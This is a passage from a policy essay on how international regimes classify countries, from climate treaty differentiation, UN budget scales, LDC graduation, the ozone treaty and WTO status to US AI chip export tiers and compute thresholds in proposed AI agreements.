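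The middle group in the Court's "spectrum" of states was more controversial, because the Court said that some states in that group now emit a great deal and have the means to act. Judge Xue Hanqin of China argued that without clear criteria the group had no legal basis in the treaties, and that governments might see it as a departure from the agreed sharing of burdens.

The treaties give no criteria for the middle group or for the others. The middle group includes both Kenya and Singapore, and membership does not establish how much either government should do. Two other judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, warned that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card", but their warning does not specify the amount either.

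The Court held that CBDR creates no new obligations and only helps in interpreting existing ones. But it said that states must cooperate to achieve concrete emissions targets or a method for working out each state's contribution. Rajamani thinks neither is achievable under the climate treaties. Governments tried concrete targets in the Kyoto Protocol, then abandoned them, and three decades of talks about a method have produced little agreement.

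Rajamani expects the opinion to have limited effect within the UN process, because the Paris Agreement lets each government decide whether its country belongs in the middle group, which action would be "meaningful", and whether to mention past emissions when it explains why its target is fair. She acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the case, so she had no obvious reason to play down the result. The draft Antalya Pact repeated the Paris version of CBDR word for word and again called on developed countries to take the lead.

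The opinion may matter more in national courts, where Rajamani says lawyers are already using it effectively. She cites the case that Greenpeace and eight citizens of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island, brought against the Netherlands. Such lawsuits depend on courts that are willing and able to rule against their own government, so they will probably put more pressure on European countries, which already had the heaviest duties, than on China or the Gulf states. South Korea may be an exception. In August 2024, its constitutional court found the country's climate law inadequate because it set no emissions targets for 2031 to 2049.

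## International rules whose country categories do change

China counts as a developing country under the climate convention, the ozone treaty and world trade rules. But it now pays a fifth of the United Nations' regular budget, up from less than 1% in the early 1990s and second only to the United States. The increase came from a formula that the UN reruns every three years. China accepted it, even though it has defended the 1992 climate lists for decades.

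The table compares four sets of rules that treat richer and poorer countries differently.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Who decides | How often | Transition period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN budget shares | National income, adjusted for debt and low income per head | World average income per head, for the discount | UN General Assembly, advised by a technical committee | Every three years | None, but incomes are averages over three and six years |
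| Least developed countries | Income per head, health and education, vulnerability to shocks | A separate one for each measure | UN General Assembly, advised by an expert committee | Every three years | Normally three years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Use of ozone-depleting chemicals per head | 0.3 kg a year | The treaty's parties | The test closed in 1999 | None |
| World Trade Organization | Nothing | None | The country itself | Whenever it chooses | None |

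### The UN budget

UN members share the organisation's costs broadly according to their capacity to pay. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) sets out how its technical committee turns this principle into a percentage for each country:

1. Statisticians average each country's gross national income over the latest three years and over the latest six, and run the calculation separately on each average.
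2. For countries below the World Bank's high-income level, they subtract an eighth of the country's foreign debt, roughly what it would repay in a year.
3. They reduce the share of any country whose income per head is below the world average. The discount is 80% of the gap, so a country with half the average income gets 40% off, and one with nine-tenths of it gets 8% off.
4. Countries above the average make up the difference, which currently adds about 13.6% to their shares.
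5. Each country then pays at least 0.001% of the budget and at most 22%. The least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.
6. The final rate is the average of the two results.

China's share has risen with its economy:

| Years | 1992–94 | 2001–03 | 2007–09 | 2013–15 | 2019–21 | 2022–24 | 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of the regular budget, % | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 15.3 | 20.0 |

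The latest increase was larger than China's growth alone would explain. Between the last two scales, its share of world income rose by about a tenth, but its share of the budget rose by almost a third. Most of the difference came from the discount for poorer countries. China's income per head, averaged across the two calculations, was $11,683, two dollars below the world average. In the three-year calculation, its income per head was slightly above the average, so China lost its discount and began helping to pay for other countries' discounts.

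The committee calls this jump a "discontinuity". The discount shrinks gradually to zero as a country approaches the average, but the full surcharge applies as soon as the country passes it. Before 1979, all members shared the cost of the discounts, which made the jump smaller. The General Assembly ended this because some countries just below the threshold were paying more towards the discounts than they received. From 1986 to 1998 it also limited how much any rate could change between scales, then phased out the limits because they created their own distortions.

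The formula also lowers bills when a country's relative position declines. For 2025–2027, Argentina's rate fell by 32% and Japan's by 14%. South Korea now pays 2.3% of the budget, more than three times Türkiye's 0.7%, while Ukraine pays 0.07%. The climate convention lists Türkiye and Ukraine in Annex I, but not South Korea.

The threshold also changes. Until the mid-1990s it was a dollar amount that governments had to vote to increase, and it stayed at $1,000 from 1948 to 1973. Since 1995 it has been the world average, which changes without a government decision. Some committee members object that this gives relief to too many countries. Of the 133 countries that receive the discount, 106 are middle-income, and when poor countries grow richer, they raise the average they must exceed to lose the discount.

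Governments still negotiate some of the most valuable terms. The 22% ceiling benefits only the United States, which would pay about 25% under the formula alone. The limit for the least developed countries cuts Bangladesh's share from 0.17% to 0.01%. Some committee members have also suggested capping the shares of the G77 and China relative to their incomes. But no government can veto its own rate. The UN General Assembly adopted the current scale by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, according to its record of *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024).

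A government also cannot keep its old rate by blocking a decision indefinitely, because each scale covers only three years and the UN needs a new one to send out its bills. A country that falls about two years behind on its payments can lose its vote in the Assembly, though the UN often makes exceptions. The Comoros had been that far behind for 32 consecutive years by 2024, and the committee again recommended letting it vote.

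The scale's main technical weakness is its old data. It uses incomes from 2017 to 2022, so in its last year the newest figures will be five years old and the oldest ten. Some committee members want to rerun the formula every year. Many others think this would make national budgets harder to plan and would require the Assembly to approve a new scale annually.

The change cost China little for a country of its size. At the 2024 budget, each percentage point was worth about $31.5 million, so the 4.75-point increase came to about $150 million a year. China's share of the separate peacekeeping budget also rose, from 18.7% in 2024 to 23.8% in 2025, according to United Nations figures. Other organisations use the scale too. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported that it raised China's share of World Health Organization dues from 15% to 20%.

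### Leaving the list of least developed countries

The UN created the category of least developed countries in 1971, and 43 countries are in it now. They get duty-free access to many markets, cheaper loans and technical help. Every three years an expert body, the Committee for Development Policy, compares them on income per head, an index of health and education, and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks.

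To leave, a country must normally pass two of the three tests at two reviews in a row. A very high income can be enough by itself, which is how oil-rich Equatorial Guinea qualified. The thresholds for leaving are stricter than those for joining. On the health and education index, for example, a country needs a score below 60 to join and at least 66 to leave. This gap and the second review keep a country near the thresholds from moving in and out after one good or bad year.

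The committee recommends a country's graduation, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses it, and the General Assembly sets the date. A country can refuse to join the list, as Zimbabwe has done, but removing a country does not formally require its consent. The government normally has three years to plan for the loss of its benefits, with help from the UN and its trading partners.

Nine countries have graduated in 55 years: Botswana (1994), Cabo Verde (2007), the Maldives (2011), Samoa (2014), Equatorial Guinea (2017), Vanuatu (2020), Bhutan (2023), São Tomé and Príncipe (2024) and Laos (2026). Several left late. The Maldives and Samoa received extra time after tsunamis, and Vanuatu after a cyclone.

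Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal were all due to leave on 24 November 2026. The Assembly had approved their graduation in 2021 and allowed five years instead of three because of the pandemic, as The Nation Thailand's *Bangladesh, Laos, Nepal graduate from least developed country category* (2021) reported. Only Laos left on time. Bangladesh had better scores on all three measures:

| 2024 review | Needed to leave | Laos | Bangladesh |
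|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | At least $1,306 | $2,503 | $2,684 |
| Health and education index | At least 66 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| Vulnerability index | At most 32 | 29.8 | 21.9 |

The figures for Laos come from The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries*, and those for Bangladesh from Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*.

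Bangladesh's interim government had kept to the 2026 date. The elected government that took office on 17 February 2026 asked the UN the next day for three more years, according to bdnews24's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). The new government blamed the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, instability in the Middle East, trouble in the country's banks and the political upheaval of 2024, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*.

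These were real difficulties, but the three tests do not include them. The Committee for Development Policy found that Bangladesh still passed comfortably, according to News Bangladesh. The rules do not allow extra time for a change of government either, but the committee thought this one unusual enough to consider. It supported an extension, provided that Bangladesh made significant progress on reforms.

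On 29 October, less than four weeks before the deadline, the Assembly postponed graduation from the LDC category to 24 November 2029 for both Bangladesh and Nepal. Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* reports that Nepal had also asked for more time, citing climate disasters, political change and disruption to trade and tourism. Uruguay introduced the resolution for the G77 and China, and no country opposed it. France, Canada and the EU spoke in favour, though the extension means the EU will continue to give up tariff revenue.

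Trade probably explains much of the difference between Laos and Bangladesh. Nearly two-thirds of Laos's goods exports go to its South-East Asian neighbours and their free-trade partners, and most should stay duty-free, according to CafeF's *Lào đạt thành tựu lịch sử sau 55 năm* (2026). In Bangladesh, 73% of exports benefit from preferences reserved for the least developed countries. Without them, the country would face an average tariff of 12.5%, according to Ajker Patrika. Laos has heavy public debt, at 87% of its gross domestic product, but graduation threatened a smaller part of its economy than of Bangladesh's.

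*Bangladesh's LDC Graduation*, an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that Bangladesh made too little use of its earlier two-year extension, and that another delay would move the deadline but leave the same work to do. This seems right as a criticism of the incentives, since a government that prepares well weakens its own case for more time. Still, factories need time to adapt to new tariffs, and closing them to keep to a UN timetable would help nobody.

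Most benefits continue after graduation. Under the EU's revised rules, Bangladesh could keep its duty-free access for three further years, until 2032, according to Textalks' *UN Extends Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation to 2029* (2026). It first met the criteria for graduation in 2018, so it would have had fourteen years to prepare for European tariffs. In 2021 its ambassador to the UN, Rabab Fatima, said that graduation "should not be a punishment; it should be a reward", according to *UN adopts resolution on Bangladesh’s graduation from LDC* (2021). Long transitions make graduation less of a punishment, but they also keep countries in a category for years after they meet the criteria to leave it.

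### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 5 gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kg per person a year of the first chemicals the protocol controlled. These were mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. A fund later covered these countries' agreed extra costs of complying, and the climate convention made a similar promise.

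Article 5 was partly an indexed category, since it depended on a quantity that governments could measure. South Korea at first consumed too much to qualify, and joined the group after its consumption fell. But the treaty did not define "developing country", so the parties had to decide which countries counted as developing. They also let countries qualify only until 1 January 1999. China qualified, and has stayed in the group despite its growth since then.

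The countries that left the developing group asked to leave. Slovenia, Cyprus, Malta, Romania and Croatia did so around the time they joined the EU, whose laws already required faster phase-outs. Their EU ties also brought four of them into Annex I. In practice, Article 5 has worked as if a country that no longer fits the developing group can be moved out only with its consent.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have instead been good at changing the duties within each group. Under the treaty's "adjustment" procedure, they can tighten the timetable for any chemical it already covers. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The new timetable binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

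In 2007 governments used this procedure to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs. The adjustment moved developing countries' main deadline from 2040 to 2030, so China's duties became much heavier even though it kept its developing-country status. The parties have reached consensus on every adjustment so far, but a government that refuses to compromise knows that the others could outvote it. Under the climate convention, such a refusal is usually enough to block a decision.

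Adjustments have a limit that matters. They cannot add a new chemical, which requires an amendment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments needed one in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. This was the Kigali Amendment, which divides the developing countries into two groups:

| Group | Freeze | First cut, 10% | Final cut |
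|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | None | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Developing group 1, including China, Brazil and all of Africa | 2024 | 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
| Developing group 2, including India, Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states | 2028 | 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

The second group shows that more categories are not necessarily better ones. Its members include hot countries that worried about the cost of new air conditioners, and India had a strong case for more time. But Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have a slower timetable than China even though they are much richer. The amendment names the group's members and sets no threshold at which they would leave it.

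US senators objected to China's place in the first group. Cooling Post's *US seeks to end China's developing country status* reported that in September 2022, before approving the amendment, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country and that UN bodies should not treat it as one. The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *The Kigali Amendment Places America at a Competitive Disadvantage* supports this demand on the grounds that China had ten more years than the United States to start cutting, and could draw on a fund to which the United States contributes the most. Several senators then introduced a bill to stop American payments until China lost its status, according to IR Insider's *US Politicians Question China's Status As A "Developing Country"*.

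The Senate's unanimous demand did not change China's status. The Senate could instruct American diplomats, but they still needed enough votes from the treaty's parties. Eighteen months after the demand, Lieberman (2024) complained in *Forcing the UN's Hand on China*, written for a free-market advocacy group, that the designation had never been updated.

The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 even though senators disliked China's lighter duties, much the same objection they had raised before Kyoto in the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Refusing to join would have cost American companies more than joining. American law already limited HFCs, and manufacturers of the replacements supported the amendment. Staying out would also have exposed the United States to a future ban on trade in HFCs with countries outside the amendment, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments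 Governing HFC Emissions*.

### Developing by declaration at the WTO

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements do not define "developing country". A member can declare itself one and then claim "special and differential treatment", which means longer deadlines, smaller commitments and help with carrying them out, as Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*. Other members can contest a particular claim, but they cannot reclassify the country. For the least developed countries, the WTO uses the UN's list.

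In 2019 the United States proposed that a country lose its claim to special treatment in future negotiations if it met any one of four criteria: membership of the OECD, membership of the G20, high-income status at the World Bank, or a share of at least 0.5% of world goods trade. China met two of them. The other members did not adopt the criteria, but American pressure still had some effect. That year Brazil and South Korea both said they would not seek special treatment in future negotiations, and Brazil won American support for its bid to join the OECD.

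China followed on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang said it would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. According to Fortune (2025), this removed a complaint that had hindered agreement with the United States on WTO reform.

China kept its status as a developing country and the special terms it already had. Kanth (2025), in *Trade*, an article for Third World Network, reports that the provisions in the agreement under which it joined remain unchanged. One of these lets China give farmers certain subsidies worth up to 8.5% of the value of their production, compared with 5% for developed countries and 10% for most developing countries. China therefore gave up only benefits it had not yet negotiated, and the organisation rarely completes a major agreement.

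The statement still has some value, because China will find it awkward to demand lighter duties in the next negotiation. Like the Baku decision on climate finance, it also separates what a country calls itself from what it gives or claims.

### What makes categories change

A rule's default matters a great deal when governments fail to agree. A UN budget scale expires after three years, and a graduating country leaves the list on its appointed date unless the Assembly postpones it, so a government that wants to keep its position has to persuade others. Under Annex I and the Montreal Protocol's Article 5, each country stays where it is if governments fail to agree. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further and recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

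The stakes differed even more than the procedures, with Bangladesh risking several hundred times as much as China relative to the size of its economy. The latest increases in the regular and peacekeeping budgets cost China somewhat over $400 million a year, or about 0.002% of its economic output. A 12.5% tariff on 73% of Bangladesh's roughly $38.7 billion in annual garment exports would come to about $3.5 billion, or somewhat under 1% of output, though foreign buyers would bear part of it. Bangladesh received a delay even though the criteria were clear and the UN did not formally need its consent.

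Kyoto-style limits on China's emissions could have cost it far more than its UN bills. A formula for Annex I might therefore have met the resistance that the budget formula avoided, and governments might have suspended it when it first applied to a large country. None of these four rules has moved a major power into a category with much heavier duties against its will, which seriously limits what we can conclude from them. Four examples are also too few to separate the effect of low stakes from that of good procedures.

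China's different responses suggest that labels matter as well as money. The UN scale gives each country a percentage without classing any as developed. When China lost most of its discount, it remained in the G77 and kept its developing status everywhere else. Joining Annex I would have changed its targets, its claim to climate money and its place in the negotiations all at once. A government has less to lose from any one change when a rule deals with each duty separately. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments also show that duties can grow substantially while the categories stay the same.

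## How AI rules sort countries and how soon the sorting goes out of date

No treaty gives countries duties to restrain AI, but the United States has sorted nearly the whole world by how many AI chips each country could buy. It announced three tiers in January 2025 and abandoned them four months later, before companies had to comply. Most treaty proposals and the European Union's AI Act attach duties to an activity, usually training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, rather than to named countries. Both methods go out of date, and some measurements of AI progress imply that a compute threshold could lose much of its meaning in a year or two.

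### The American tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. According to The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule limited exports of advanced chips and of the most capable models. It did not limit what a country could train on chips it already had, so it was a trade control and not an AI restraint regime. Its drafters still had to decide which countries to group together.

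The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and much of Western Europe. The White House described them as places that protect technology well and share American interests. The bottom tier was mainly countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The middle tier was everyone else, about 120 countries according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. The tiers were political judgements, and no measured quantity moved a country between them.

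| Tier | What buyers there could import |
|---|---|
| Top | Chips with minimal restrictions |
| Middle, small orders | Up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, outside the national limit |
| Middle, ordinary buyers | 50,000 H100s in total per country, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington |
| Middle, approved companies | Up to 320,000 H100s, under strict security requirements |
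| Bottom | None |

Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power. The figures come from *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* (Tom's Hardware), and *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (Digital Policy Alert) gives the same national limits.

The middle tier had the same fault as the non-Annex I group in the climate convention, because it was made up of whatever countries were left over. Ken Glueck, an executive at the American software company Oracle, complained that Israel shared a tier with Yemen. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely among all of them. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland, both outside the top tier, also objected.

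The Trump administration announced in mid-May 2025, days before the main requirements were due to take effect, that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, thought the rule would burden companies and harm relations with second-tier countries, according to Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules*. American chipmakers and seven Republican senators had also warned that the limits would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. It is hard to tell how much the second-tier governments' complaints mattered compared with those of companies that wanted to sell them chips.

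### What replaced the tiers

BIS promised a new rule in May 2025 and took eighteen months to publish one. In the meantime it changed the treatment of individual countries piece by piece.

China's position improved slightly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the agency would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Chinese companies had also found a way to get chips outside China, which The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Framework, which had governed access to AI chips worldwide.

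Early in 2026 the Commerce Department considered sorting buyers by the size of their orders. Its draft rule would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Larger buyers would have needed prior authorisation and might have had to accept inspections. For an operator planning 200,000 or more in one country, the draft would have required talks between governments and a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. An American official said it was an early draft and not settled policy.

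The United Arab Emirates, which was in the middle tier in January 2025, rose furthest. In July 2026 BIS moved it into Country Group A:5, a list of favoured destinations for sensitive exports, and let its government and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives several reasons, including the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to prevent diversion of technology, and its promise to match its AI spending at home with investment in American data centres. None of these reasons is a measure of the country's AI capability.

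The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the Diffusion Framework. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it judged that chips sent there were more likely than usual to reach prohibited users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report each month. BIS may add more countries, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

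| Country | January 2025 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Middle tier | Not among the countries that need a licence |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle tier | Favoured group, but chips need a licence unless all parties have prior approval |
| Singapore | Middle tier | Licence needed, except for American companies |
| China | Bottom tier | Case-by-case review for some chips, with new limits on renting them abroad |

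Countries moved quickly because one government made every decision. Singapore had no veto like the one Article 4.2(f) of the climate convention gave countries facing addition to Annex I. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported the Singapore government's reply that it was "a trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Singapore could ask American officials to review the details, but the requirement still applied.

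A category that one government can change at will follows that government's interests, which may have little to do with the facts the category is supposed to track. The new listings had some evidence behind them. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies says that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years had passed through South-East Asia. But BIS did not set a level of diversion above which a country needs licences, so Singapore cannot know how far it would have to reduce diversion to get off the list. Israel has a similar complaint. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's exemptions because Israel is outside the favoured groups. The United Arab Emirates has been in one of those groups since July.

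The most novel part of the November rule classifies customers by where their company is headquartered, whereas the Diffusion Framework had mostly classified the places where chips were installed. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies from China and other embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s.

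### Sorting by activity

A compute threshold avoids most arguments about which countries are rich, trustworthy or advanced. A developer has extra duties if its training run exceeds the threshold, wherever the developer is based. The threshold works like an indexed category. A country with no large AI projects today would come under the heavier rules as soon as one of its developers started a big enough run, without a vote to reclassify the country.

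Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them specify thresholds, which differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The table also includes the EU AI Act and shows an estimate of how many H100s a developer would need to reach each threshold in a month.

| Proposal | Licence, monitoring or extra duties above | Ban above | H100s needed to reach the ban in a month |
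|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None given | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 1 million |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 1 million |
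| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No ban | – |

The last column assumes that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of this. At that rate, one chip performs about 10^21 operations in a month, and 10,000 chips perform about 10^25.

The American country limits were loose by the standards of these proposals. By the same arithmetic, a middle-tier country with 50,000 H100s could have performed 5 × 10^25 operations a month, enough to break the bans in two of the four proposals. Even a single order of 1,700 chips, which needed no licence, would have been enough to break the strictest ban. The Diffusion Framework was meant to keep most of the world's computing power in friendly hands, a much weaker aim than preventing anyone from training a dangerous model.

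Under a limit on total operations, a developer can also make up for having fewer chips by running them longer. With 1,000 H100s, it could reach 10^25 operations in ten months. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, therefore also proposes a limit on computing speed, as does Aguirre. The ban in *A Narrow Path* starts at 10^19 operations a second, roughly 10,000 H100s at full speed, and Aguirre's starts at ten times that. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s.

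None of the four proposals varies compute limits among participating countries. They mainly distinguish countries inside the agreement from those outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that Scher and colleagues would restrict outsiders' access to chips, chip-making equipment and cloud computing, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would control exports of chips and chip-making equipment. So a poor country with no AI industry would have the same limit as the United States if it joined, and might lose access to chips if it did not.

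### Who could change a threshold

A threshold on training compute needs to be revised both down and up. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. Finke is mainly concerned with when it should rise because safety research has made larger models acceptable. If governments left the threshold unchanged, the agreement would loosen a little every month, even though none of them had decided that this was safe.

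The proposals give more detail on the numerical thresholds than on the votes needed to change them. Scher and colleagues, like Miotti and colleagues, would give a new international body a role in adjusting thresholds. Aguirre and Al Ramiah and colleagues concentrate on technical and legal controls. Finke observes that little attention has gone to how to weaken or end an agreement, because early work naturally focused on the restrictions.

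Finke considers several ways to decide on a higher limit. The agreement could expire on a fixed date unless the signatories voted to extend it, but companies that expected it to lapse would spend the last months preparing to build bigger models. A council of experts could decide when larger training runs were safe, but governments might not accept its judgement. Finke recommends a fixed period and a new organisation, set up at the start, to specify the conditions for relaxing the limit once the period ended. A signatory could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

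The EU AI Act has a working revision procedure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The duties are the same for American, Chinese and European developers that offer models in the EU. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

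The Commission can also change the number. The Act directs it to do so when technological progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes a change necessary. The Commission uses a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. To block the change, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the governments need a qualified majority, meaning most states, representing most of the EU's population.

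In the climate talks a few governments could block a change to the annexes, but under the AI Act objectors need a majority to block a change. The AI Act's rule seems much better suited to a technology that changes quickly. However, the EU's members had already transferred lawmaking powers to common institutions. The United States and China have no such arrangement with each other, and an international body that could lower an American company's training limit over Washington's objection would be far more radical.

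### Who has the computing power now

Sorting countries by AI capability would probably start with their computing power, which is extremely unequal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, presumably mostly American cloud and AI companies. It attributed 1.12 million, or 5.5%, to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

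These shares are by owner, and counting by location gives China more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large systems, and China 15%. These shares are rough because the sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. The two measures would also sort some countries quite differently. If a Chinese company rents an American company's data centre in Malaysia, the computing power counts towards Malaysia's total by location and America's by ownership, but not towards China's by either measure.

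An indexed category is only as current as its data, and governments measure greenhouse gas emissions much better than anyone measures AI chips. Epoch has located the facilities that house only 15% of the chips, although it searched only for large sites and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips may have untraceable owners. Those chips are surely scattered among many buyers, but a million H100s could reach the limit set by even the loosest proposed ban in a month, so the uncertainty is large compared with what an agreement would be trying to control.

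### How quickly others get the same capability

Countries that don't train frontier models can still use ones that are almost as good. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough chips can download and run them. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that these open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months for cyber skills alone, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

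If those estimates are right, a list of countries with access to a given level of cyber capability could be wrong within half a year. This matters more for duties about use, such as screening customers or protecting infrastructure from attack, than for duties about training. A country that downloads a model from abroad has not shown that it could build the next one, and most of the cost is in building models. The gap would also widen if the few foreign companies on which many countries' apparent capability depends stopped publishing the weights of future models.

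Training a model to a given capability also takes less compute over time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by a factor of *rᵗ* after *t* years, so a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln *r* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At *r* = 3, this is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall | Thousandfold fall |
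|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The loosest ban in the proposals sets a compute limit a thousand times higher than the strictest. A model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would fit under a limit of 10^24 in 1.7 to 6.3 years, depending on how fast the compute needed falls. A national limit on chips goes out of date in the same way. Suppose the United States had held a middle-tier country to 50,000 H100s for two years. If the compute needed fell threefold a year (*r* = 3), the country could by the end have trained models that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. At *r* = 6, the figure is 36 times.

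As training requires less compute, more sites could do it. Suppose a capability today requires 100,000 H100s running for a month. If the compute required fell tenfold, a facility with 10,000 H100s, drawing about 10 megawatts, would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. After a thousandfold fall, the project would need only 100 H100s and about 0.1 megawatts, and the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size. Few of them have AI chips, but they would have enough power.

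Those smaller sites are also much harder to find. Satellites can reliably identify a facility of 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, unless its owner is hiding it. A facility of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Smaller sites would therefore make it easier for a government to hide that its country no longer belonged in a category with lighter duties.

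### The dispute over the rate

The result depends heavily on *r*, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. Epoch's 2024 study of language models found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *r* about 2.8. The uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, which puts *r* between roughly 5 and 1.8. Estimates that use a wider set of tests and include newer training methods are higher, at around 6.

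The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, who led the strictest proposal in the comparison above. He looked at how quickly developers reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Unlike the pioneers, these developers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on text written by stronger models. Catch-up speed is therefore the more relevant measure for predicting when another country will cross a line that the leaders have already crossed. But small models that imitate large ones often do better on tests than in real work, so 60 is probably too high as a measure of general capability.

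Hans Gundlach and colleagues offer opposing evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Their tests of the main innovations on small models, plus an allowance for untested improvements, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remainder came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

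A hundredfold gain over eleven years means a tenfold gain every five and a half years. If small projects improve that slowly, a country with few chips will take much longer to catch up than the table suggests, and most of the benefit of better algorithms will go to developers that already have the most computing power. This seriously challenges the faster estimates, but less so for the last few years, because the experiments stopped at 2023 and did not cover much of what trailing developers now do, such as learning from stronger models.

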